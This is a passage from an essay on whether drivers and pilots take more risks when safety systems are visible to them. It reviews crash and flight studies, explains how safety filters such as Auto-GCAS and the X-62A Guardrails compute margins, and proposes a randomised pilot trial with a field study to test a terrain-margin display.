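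Stability control is partly visible to drivers, because American regulations require a light that shows when it has failed. We therefore cannot infer from its record what would happen without a failure light, or how drivers would behave with a gauge that showed how close they were to a skid. Some would probably slow down on wet bends, and others would treat the gauge as a challenge.

Forward collision warning alerts a driver that the car is about to hit something in front, while automatic emergency braking applies the brakes. Jessica Cicchino estimated their effects in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017). PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety agency, later did the same with far more vehicles in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*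 (2022).

| Equipment on the car behind | Cicchino: fewer front-to-rear crashes | PARTS: fewer front-to-rear crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Low-speed automatic braking without a warning | 43 per cent | No separate estimate |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50 per cent | 49 per cent |

In a 2025 update, PARTS estimated the reduction from automatic braking at 46 per cent for cars from the 2015–2017 model years and 52 per cent for those from 2021–2023. Both analyses compared cars that had the equipment with similar cars that did not. In the early years buyers often paid extra for it, so part of the difference could be because those buyers cared more about safety.

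As with fighters, warnings prevented fewer crashes than automatic action. But this comparison does not test transparency, because most cars that brake automatically also warn the driver. The low-speed systems offer a closer test, since they brake without a forward collision warning and still prevented many crashes. They worked only at town speeds, so the gap between their 43 per cent and the other systems' 50 per cent may reflect the wider speed range of those systems rather than any benefit from the warning. Measuring that benefit would require comparing cars that have the same automatic braking, with and without the warning.

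### Taxis with anti-lock brakes

The best-known field evidence that drivers use up a safety margin comes from a Munich taxi company in the 1980s. Some of its taxis had anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can brake hard and still steer. The others had ordinary brakes but were otherwise identical. The taxis had 747 accidents over three years, according to Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?* (1994). Those with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference was not statistically significant.

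The researchers also looked for changes in driving. They fitted accelerometers to 20 of the taxis and found that very hard braking was more common with anti-lock brakes. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a car had, recorded sharper cornering, poorer lane-keeping and more conflicts with other traffic in the taxis with anti-lock brakes. Gerald Wilde used the study as central evidence for risk homeostasis.

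This comparison is much better than those for fighters because the two groups of taxis worked for the same company in the same city during the same years. Taxi drivers also had a reason to hurry, as a pilot in combat has a reason to fly low. But drivers behind the taxis may have caused part of the result. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer accidents that were their own driver's fault and more that were not. A car that stops sharply is easier to run into, so some of the extra accidents could have happened even if the taxi drivers took no more risks.

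American crash data support this explanation. Evans and Gerrish's *Antilock brakes and risk of front and rear impact in two-vehicle crashes* (1996) found that on wet roads anti-lock brakes cut a car's risk of hitting the vehicle ahead by about a third, but increased its risk of being hit from behind by almost as much. Kahane and Dang's *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009), which used many more years of data, found almost no net effect on fatal crashes, but a 6 per cent reduction in cars' involvement in crashes of all kinds. Fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians offset a rise in fatal crashes in which the car left the road. These national figures fit a partial change in drivers' behaviour, but do not support the strict claim that drivers always cancel the whole benefit.

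None of these comparisons varied a display. The taxi drivers knew which brakes they had and could feel the difference in an emergency stop. A Norwegian study, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes among taxi drivers* (1997), bears more directly on whether it matters that people can feel a protection. Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo measured how closely taxis followed the vehicle ahead on the road to Oslo airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed more closely than those without, but airbags made no such difference. The result fits the idea that people respond most to protection they can use. However, the drivers had not received their cars at random, and impatient drivers may have preferred cars with better brakes.

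### Drivers who learn what the car will allow

Recent driver assistance comes closer to giving people a setting they can exploit. Adaptive cruise control keeps a chosen speed and slows for traffic ahead, and lane centring steers. Monfort, Reagan and colleagues followed 40 drivers in the Boston area for *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering in free flow traffic* (2022). On major highways the drivers were 24 per cent more likely to exceed the speed limit with the assistance on than when driving manually. Comparing the same people with and without it removes differences in character. But the drivers chose when to switch it on, and may have done so on stretches where they would have sped anyway.

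Automation can affect drivers' attention as well as their speed. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers. Those whose cars had lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning. The groups were small, but the result supports the long-standing complaint that short simulator sessions miss what people do once they are used to a system.

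In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported an experiment in which 14 people drove Teslas for a month. The cars displayed a reminder when the driver seemed inattentive and gave stronger warnings if the driver still seemed inattentive. The drivers received 3,858 reminders in about 12,000 miles of assisted driving. Over the month, they became quicker to respond to a reminder before it escalated, and many kept doing other things between reminders. They had learned where the threshold was and stayed just within it, as an aggressive pilot might do with the chevrons.

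These drivers risked very little in learning the sequence, whereas a pilot who misjudges a gap may hit a mountain. The institute also had no comparison group whose cars followed the same rules but hid the reminders, so the drivers might have developed the same habits without them. Still, this is good evidence that ordinary people quickly learn a safety system's timing when they have something to gain from it, even without being taught.

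### What airline pilots do with a traffic display

TCAS, the airliner system involved in the Überlingen collision, has long used a display that shows danger developing. A cockpit screen marks nearby aircraft, and a traffic advisory alerts the crew to look for one that may come too close. The advisory normally comes some seconds before any instruction to climb or descend, which gives the crew time to prepare.

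Pilots follow TCAS instructions less exactly than the designers assumed. Kuchar and Drumm, in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), report on radar recordings from the Boston area. Pilots responded as promptly and strongly as the TCAS calculations require in only 13 per cent of cases. In 63 per cent they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24 per cent they moved the opposite way. These figures compare pilots with an assumed ideal response, not with crews who had a different display. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged the instruction unnecessary, but radar cannot show what was visible from the cockpit.

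These figures are a strong reason to automate the last step when a late or wrong response would be fatal, as Auto-GCAS does. They do not show whether the traffic screen made pilots more likely to disobey instructions. A pilot who has watched a symbol on the screen for half a minute may have formed a plan that conflicts with the instruction, but may also be better prepared to follow the instruction.

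Under international rules, pilots must not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, but some do. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, described several such incidents in a 2005 safety bulletin, *Incorrect use of the TCAS traffic display*. The pilots had worked out their own avoiding action from the display, which shows the bearing of other aircraft imprecisely and does not show their crews' intentions. Sometimes they made the situation worse. The bulletin shows that the display can prompt early manoeuvres, but not how often it does, because crews who look at it and carry on as cleared have nothing to report.

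The service record cannot isolate the effect of the traffic display, since airliners with TCAS generally have one. Chappell, Billings and colleagues varied the display in a simulator experiment before TCAS became widespread, reported in *Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System (TCAS II) in Simulated Air Carrier Operations* (1989). They gave three groups of airline crews different amounts of traffic information and a fourth group no TCAS. More information did not change how quickly or accurately crews followed TCAS instructions. Crews who could see conflicting traffic on the display used it to manoeuvre away from the danger before TCAS issued an instruction. These crews were flying ordinary airline routes and had nothing to gain by staying close to other aircraft.

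## How to test the effect of the display

The early TCAS experiment gave similar crews different displays, a comparison that service records cannot provide. A test of the chevrons would have to do the same with pilots who have something to gain by flying low. Lyons and colleagues called for such research but did not say how to do it, so the simulator trial and field study below are proposals. They borrow methods from published experiments, but no source recommends the whole programme.

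Both studies need a measure of how close a pilot came to the last safe moment, and the safety filter itself can supply one.

### What a safety filter can compute

The obvious measure for Auto-GCAS is what Hobbs and colleagues call the time available, meaning how long the aircraft could stay on its present path before a fly-up would only just clear the ground. In the earlier example of a 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses 125 metres of height a second and needs about 210 metres to pull out. At a height of $H$ metres over flat ground, the time available in seconds is therefore

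$$T = \frac{H - 210}{125}.$$

This gives about 3.1 seconds at 600 metres and 1.5 seconds at 400 metres.

To determine whether to start a fly-up, the software only has to calculate whether one starting now would clear the terrain. To display how many seconds remain before a fly-up must start, it could repeat the calculation for one starting half a second from now, then a second from now, and so on until one would hit the ground. This estimate holds only if the pilot stays on the present path. If the pilot steepens the dive, two seconds can become one almost at once.

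Control engineers often use a more general measure, the control barrier function. This is a number that is positive inside the safe region and reaches zero at its boundary, and some available control input must always be able to stop it from going negative. Hobbs and colleagues explain the idea with a car approaching a wall. If $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the hardest possible braking, one suitable function is

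$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The second term is the stopping distance. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If the wall is 50 metres away, $h$ is 25 metres, and the driver has 1.25 seconds before $h$ reaches zero. At 30 metres per second and the same distance, $h$ is about −6 metres. The car has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer stop it in time.

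A filter can use any function that reaches zero in the right place. Cubing $h$ would not move the boundary, but two chevrons driven by the cubed value would close at a very different pace. Time is a better choice for a display because a pilot can relate it directly to how long a recovery takes.

Mountains and aerodynamics make the function much harder to find for an aircraft. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) presents one that uses a simulated F-16's current state instead of repeatedly predicting its path. It recovered the aircraft in 849 of 850 randomly chosen dives, but pilots who could see the margin would not choose their dives at random.

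Displaying a computed margin is also feasible. *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*, a NASA paper, describes a system that converts the calculated limits of safe manoeuvring into marks for airspeed, vertical speed and bank angle on the pilot's main flight display.

### Flight tests on the X-62A

The most detailed example comes from the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024, with a human pilot at the controls. Their filter, Guardrails, enforced limits on altitude, g and position, separately and in combination, over 14 test points. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

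Like Auto-GCAS, Guardrails has a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It predicts where the aircraft would go if the turn began now, then finds the smallest margin along that path:

$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{h_b(\phi_b(T,x)),\ \min_{0 \leq \theta \leq T} h(\phi_b(\theta,x))\right\}.$$

Here $\phi_b(\theta,x)$ is the aircraft's state $\theta$ seconds into the turn, and $h$ is its margin from the limit, such as its height above a minimum altitude. $T$ is how far ahead the filter predicts, and $h_b$ indicates whether the aircraft has completed the turn by then. If $h_I$ is zero or more, the backup manoeuvre will keep the aircraft within its limits. A display could show $h_I$ because it is a number, unlike the definition of the safe set for Auto-GCAS, which gave only a yes or no.

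Guardrails differs from Auto-GCAS in how it takes control. An Auto-GCAS fly-up replaces the pilot's commands all at once, but Guardrails mixes them with the backup commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max\{0,h_I\}}.$$

The blending value $\lambda$ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from the boundary and reaches 1 at the boundary. The constant $\beta$ determines how late the filter takes over. If $h_I$ were in seconds and $\beta$ were 1, the filter would have 5 per cent of the control at three seconds, 37 per cent at one second and 90 per cent at a tenth of a second.

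In the altitude test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet. Guardrails kept the aircraft between them, and $\lambda$ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control. In another test, the pilot rolled hard towards a boundary on the map for about 25 seconds, while the filter held the aircraft parallel to it. Guardrails also restricted the commands to between 0.2 and 4 g, but the aircraft briefly went outside this range by fractions of a g because its response was more complicated than in the model.

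Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but they describe two problems near the altitude floor. Guardrails began to act relatively far above the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot kept pushing against the limit. Stronger blending would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. The designers decided that the pilot's control mattered more, much as the designers of Auto-GCAS ranked not impeding the pilot above avoiding a collision.

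A filter of this kind has two quantities worth displaying, the margin $h_I$ and the filter's share of control $\lambda$. A pilot who moves the stick and gets half the expected response might suspect a fault if nothing showed that the filter was responsible. But even without a display, the weak response would give the pilot some sense of the margin. A system that switches all at once is a better choice for a first experiment on displays, because its pilots would have no comparable cue without chevrons.

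The flights tested the filter, not a display, and the pilot flew at the limits because the test plan required it, so they don't show how close pilots would choose to fly. However, the artificial floor could be useful in later research because pilots could dive at an imaginary ridge thousands of feet above the real ground and feel real g forces with little danger of hitting anything.

### When the controller is software

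Safety filters can also supervise controllers that are hard to verify, such as neural networks. Hobbs and Li call run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, because researchers cannot yet prove enough about how neural networks will behave. Engineers can verify the filter instead, and according to Hobbs and colleagues, the filter does not have to be verified again each time the controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend having some confidence in the controller itself. Artificial intelligence can fly the X-62A, although a human flew it in the Guardrails tests.

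This research has its own version of behavioural adaptation. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) warns that software trained with a safety filter always risks becoming dependent on it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) disabled the filter and the penalty tied to it in three simulated control tasks. The system strayed about twice as far from its target in one task and about three times as far in another. This could mean that the software relied on the filter, or only that the filter had helped it learn.

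A learning program can find out by trial and error where a filter will step in, even without chevrons. Pilots may be able to do the same, so a trial of the chevrons should end with a session in which everyone knows that Auto-GCAS is off. If pilots who had used the chevrons then flew closer to the ground than the others, they would have kept the habit of flying low when the system could no longer protect them.

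### Four groups of pilots

A proposed simulator trial would randomly assign pilots to four groups. All four would have the same automatic fly-up, audible warning and training.

| Group | Visual information in flight | Information afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No display | None about Auto-GCAS | None |
| Status only | Whether the system is on, off, inhibited or failed | None |
| Status plus margin | Status and the chevrons | None |
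| Explanation afterwards | Status | A replay of each fly-up and close approach, with the terrain that mattered |

Each of the other groups differs from the status-only group in one respect. Comparison with the group that has no display measures the effect of the status indication and provides the baseline that the tests of the SAT model lacked. Comparison with the chevron group measures what the margin adds, and comparison with the last group measures what an explanation adds when nobody has to read it in flight. Keeping the audible warning the same in every group avoids the problem in the Toronto driving experiment, which presented the bars and the beeps together.

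The chevrons would have to appear at a fixed time before the fly-up, because changing the timing would change the treatment. Three seconds would be a reasonable start, since a pilot needs at least two seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. A later trial could vary the timing.

The test could also vary which limit the pilot sees. In *Risk Perception in Ecological Information Systems* (Comans, Borst and colleagues, 2013), 16 professional pilots used a synthetic view of the ground to avoid terrain. They cleared the terrain by a wider margin when the display showed a limit set by rules as well as the physical constraints. The chevrons mark something close to the last physical chance to recover. Chevrons that met at the minimum authorised height might still help pilots anticipate trouble, without showing them how much farther they could go.

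### Making low flying worthwhile

The participants should be trained fighter pilots, because students have neither the habits that Auto-GCAS is supposed to leave unchanged nor the skill to fly close to its threshold. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, showed that researchers can recruit such pilots for a realistic experiment. They put 14 military pilots and 14 novices in an F-16 training device to direct four robotic aircraft against enemy air defences. Each person flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, and in some of them the system gave inaccurate advice about which targets were real. CAE both ran and paid for the experiment. The pilots were on average 17 years older than the novices, so differences between the two groups are hard to interpret.

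The proposed trial would need three kinds of flight:

- An ordinary transit, on which pilots gain nothing by flying low.
- A low-level attack, in which staying behind ridges reduces the chance that a simulated radar will find the aircraft.
- A fight near the ground against another participant, with a published ranking of the results.

Without the last two, the trial would repeat the main weakness of the earlier experiments, in which hardly anyone benefited from a smaller margin. The penalty for crashing matters just as much. If pilots lose only a few points for a crash, everyone will be reckless, and if a crash ends their participation, everyone may be unusually careful. Researchers could adjust the penalty in a preliminary study until experienced pilots without a display fly roughly as they do on recorded training flights.

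*Safety with Agency* (2025) offers a precedent for this kind of task. It had people drive at the edge of control in a realistic racing simulator with no assistance, a conventional safety filter, or a filter designed to preserve the driver's sense of control. The new filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with no assistance, and drivers found it more comfortable than the conventional one. The experiment varied how the filter behaved, but researchers could use the same approach to vary what the filter shows the driver.

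Each pilot would fly one baseline session with Auto-GCAS working but no display, then five weekly one-hour sessions in the assigned group, and finally the session with the system off. A single afternoon would mostly measure how pilots react to a new display. Switching the same pilots between displays would need fewer people, but a pilot who had learned the threshold from the chevrons would still know it after they were removed.

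Auto-GCAS would fail on a few flights. In some cases, its monitors would detect the fault and the status indication would change. In others, an undetected navigation error would make the chevrons wrong, but the status indication would not change. Pilots would know that failures were possible but not when to expect them. The failures have to be rare because pilots who encounter one every session will justifiably stop trusting the system.

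The timing of the failures also needs care. Scielzo and Lin found that the accuracy of the first few recommendations largely set people's trust for the rest of a mission. A failure in the first ten minutes could therefore affect trust more than the display does. Scheduling failures at random times after the first two weeks would let pilots form habits before the first failure.

### What to measure

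The main measure would be the least time available on each approach to the ground. Researchers should compare the whole distribution, because dangerous cases may not show up in an average. For example, a pilot might recover with 3 seconds available on all ten approaches without chevrons, but with 3.4 seconds on nine approaches and 0.5 on the tenth with them. The average would rise to 3.1 seconds, even though the pilot came much closer to the ground on the most dangerous approach.

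The second primary measure is the number of activations per hour. Combined with the time available, it distinguishes a pilot who flies close to the threshold without triggering a fly-up from one who rarely goes near the ground. Pilots should be able to switch the system off, as they can in the aircraft, and the simulator should record when they do.

Researchers would count how many failures each pilot noticed and measure how long it took. Reporting the fault or climbing to a safe height would count as noticing. Researchers would also have to count false reports, because otherwise a pilot who reported a fault every few minutes would get a perfect score. If each group had 20 pilots and each pilot met three failures, there would be 60 cases per group. That would be about enough to detect an increase in the share noticed from 50 to 75 per cent, if the cases were independent.

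Attention, workload and trust would be secondary measures. Eye tracking could show whether the chevrons draw a pilot's gaze away from the terrain. Questionnaires after each flight could cover workload and include separate questions on whether the pilot trusts the system to save the aircraft and whether the pilot trusts it not to interfere. Scielzo and Lin recommend repeated ratings during a mission. The ratings they collected closely followed the accuracy of the advice but had no significant relationship with performance, so they cannot replace a record of how people flew. Scielzo and Lin also lost much of their data from wrist sensors, partly because the metal cockpit blocked the wireless signal, and urge others to test such equipment thoroughly first.

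### Why crashes cannot be the outcome

A trial needs enough events to distinguish a real difference from chance. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. They also accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If two groups fly for the same number of hours and the event rate in one is $R$ times the rate in the other, the number of events needed in the group with the lower rate is approximately

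$$E = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2(1+1/R)}{(\ln R)^2}.$$

The group with the higher rate will have $R$ times as many.

| Rise in the event rate | Events in the lower group | Events in the higher group |
|---|---|---|
| 33 per cent | 166 | 221 |
| 50 per cent | 80 | 120 |
| 100 per cent | 25 | 49 |

Before Auto-GCAS, F-16s crashed into terrain about 2.6 times a year. At that rate, collecting 80 crashes for one group would take about 31 years. With the system, it would take about 2,400 years, assuming ten uncorrected approaches every six years and the simple crash model's invented failure chance of 0.02, and no organisation would let such a study run to the end.

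Near-activations are much more common. A researcher could define one as an approach on which the time available falls below two seconds without a fly-up. If pilots averaged four an hour in the simulator without chevrons and six an hour with them, 20 hours of flying in each group would produce the 80 and 120 events.

In practice 20 hours would be too few, because events from the same pilot are not independent, and one risk-taking pilot could account for half of them. At five hours per pilot, four pilots per group would be enough if they all had the same underlying rate of events. But if individual rates varied with a standard deviation of 40 per cent of the average, each group would need about 20 pilots. Even with unlimited hours per pilot, each group would still need about 16. If the baseline session predicted half of the variation between pilots, about 12 per group would be enough.

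Four groups of 20 would require 80 fighter pilots, which is a lot. A smaller study could assign most of its pilots to the status-only and status-plus-margin groups, since the argument about the chevrons depends on comparing those two, and accept less certainty about the other groups.

Previous experiments were much smaller. *Design and evaluation of a constraint-based head-up display for helicopter obstacle avoidance* reports that 12 pilots tried two kinds of display at low altitude, with no significant effect on objective performance. With two groups of six pilots and the variation assumed above, the proposed trial could reliably detect only a rise of about 120 per cent, so the Air Force would learn very little from a null result.

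Near-activations stand in for crashes in this test, and they could mislead. A pilot who comes within a second of the threshold on purpose, already pulling up, is in less danger than one who has not seen the ridge. Researchers should therefore record the pilot's control movements on each close approach. The hidden failures also help, because the simulator can show whether a pilot who comes close would have cleared the ground without help from the system.

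### A field study from flight recorders

A simulator cannot reproduce the fear of hitting the ground, so the next step would be to study how pilots fly in service. Hobbs and colleagues note that the requirements for Auto-GCAS include recording data about every activation, but a study would also need data on approaches that did not end in an activation. Analysts could later calculate the time available from the aircraft's recorded position, speed and attitude and the same terrain map. They would need several readings a second, because an aircraft in the 30-degree dive loses 125 metres every second.

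The calculation should use the same safety buffers for every flight, whichever protection mode the pilot selected. Otherwise a pilot who switched to the "min" mode, which allows lower flying, would appear to have gained time without flying any differently.

There are three possible sources of variation in what pilots see, none of them as clean as a simulator experiment.

| Comparison | Main problem | Remedy |
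|---|---|---|
| Pilots with the chevrons on or off | Bold or cautious pilots may prefer to have them | Assign the default setting to squadrons at random |
| Squadrons that get new software at different times | The release may change the fly-up, and training changes over the year | Change only the display, randomise the order, and compare with squadrons still waiting |
| Aircraft types with different displays | Missions, handling and recovery calculations differ | Match flights by terrain, speed and task, and treat the result as weak evidence |

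Varying the default setting is the most promising approach, because every pilot could still turn the chevrons on or off. Analysts would compare squadrons by the default they were given, regardless of the setting each pilot chose. Suppose that 80 per cent of pilots used the chevrons where the default was on and 30 per cent where it was off. If the default-on squadrons had 10 near-activations per 100 low-level hours and the default-off squadrons had 8, the difference of 2 would come from the half of pilots whose setting the default had changed, so the effect among those pilots would be about 4 more per 100 hours. This holds only if the default affects flying solely by changing whether pilots use the chevrons, so flight leads would have to brief both sets of squadrons in the same way.

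At those rates the study would need several thousand low-level hours in each set of squadrons, and more to allow for differences between squadrons. It would also need many squadrons. If it had only one in the mountains with the chevrons on and one near the coast with them off, more recordings would not separate the effect of the display from the effect of the terrain.

A staggered release would be useful when a fleet gets Auto-GCAS for the first time. The Air Force could switch on the fly-up everywhere and add the chevrons squadron by squadron over the following year. That would separate the effect of the chevrons from that of the fly-up, since the two have so far been introduced together. Comparing aircraft types would be the cheapest test but would provide the weakest evidence.

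### Consent, secrecy and discipline

Tests that secretly disable Auto-GCAS or hide a known failure from the pilot should be run only in the simulator. A field study should therefore leave the status indication unchanged and vary only the chevrons. Assigning the chevrons at random is easier to justify because experienced pilots disagree about whether they help. An independent safety board should still review the results as they come in and be able to stop the study.

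Voluntary consent is hard to ensure in a squadron because the person asking may outrank the pilot. Influential supporters of a study can also make it awkward for pilots to refuse, and Lyons and colleagues write that their research depended on such supporters for access to pilots. Researchers from outside the chain of command should recruit the participants, and commanders should not learn who refused.

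Secrecy limits what researchers can publish. An enemy could benefit from knowing where and how low a squadron flies, or exactly when the software takes over. Analysts with security clearance could study the full recordings and release only ratios, such as the number of near-activations with chevrons divided by the number without. Outsiders could not check this analysis, so a second cleared team should repeat it.

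Pilots' fear of discipline may be harder to deal with. Recordings detailed enough for the study would also show which pilots had flown below their authorised height. Removing names would not help much, because a squadron has only a few dozen pilots and they know who flew on a given night. An organisation outside the squadron should hold the data, under a written rule that commanders cannot use it to punish pilots. The rule would need an exception for deliberate and extreme recklessness, agreed with the pilots beforehand.

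Pilots who know that someone is studying their margins will probably fly more carefully. If they all do so equally, the comparison is still valid, although the difference may be smaller. Old recordings would avoid this problem, but the pilots in them never agreed to take part. One compromise would be to use old recordings, with an ethics board's approval, to establish how pilots normally fly, and to ask for consent before changing anyone's display.

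### Which result would favour which design

Researchers should decide in advance what each result would mean, because both sides of the debate could find support in an ambiguous one.

| Result | Design it would favour |
|---|---|
| With chevrons, pilots recover earlier on all three kinds of flight, including their closest approaches | Chevrons on by default |
| With chevrons, pilots come closer in attacks and fights and notice no more failures | Status only, with the chevrons off by default or removed |
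| With chevrons, pilots recover earlier in transit but come closer in combat | A cue tied to the minimum authorised height, or chevrons that appear only in transit |
| The status indication helps pilots notice failures and does not reduce their margins | A status indication in every aircraft, whatever happens to the chevrons |
| Replays lead to fewer close approaches in later weeks | Explanations in debriefing |
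| Replays lead pilots to compete over how close they came | Replays for instructors and maintenance staff only |

If the trial found no clear difference, its usefulness would depend on how large a rise in uncorrected approaches it could rule out. In the simple crash model, a display that cut the chance of failure by a quarter was worthwhile as long as uncorrected approaches rose by less than about 33 per cent. Ruling out a rise of that size would be reassuring if the display really brought such a benefit, but ruling out only a doubling would not settle the question.

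Pilots' use of the off switch could also overturn the result. If the chevrons led to 20 per cent more near-activations but stopped pilots from turning Auto-GCAS off, they could still prevent crashes overall, as in the simple crash model. It would then be better to keep the chevrons and train pilots not to fly by them.
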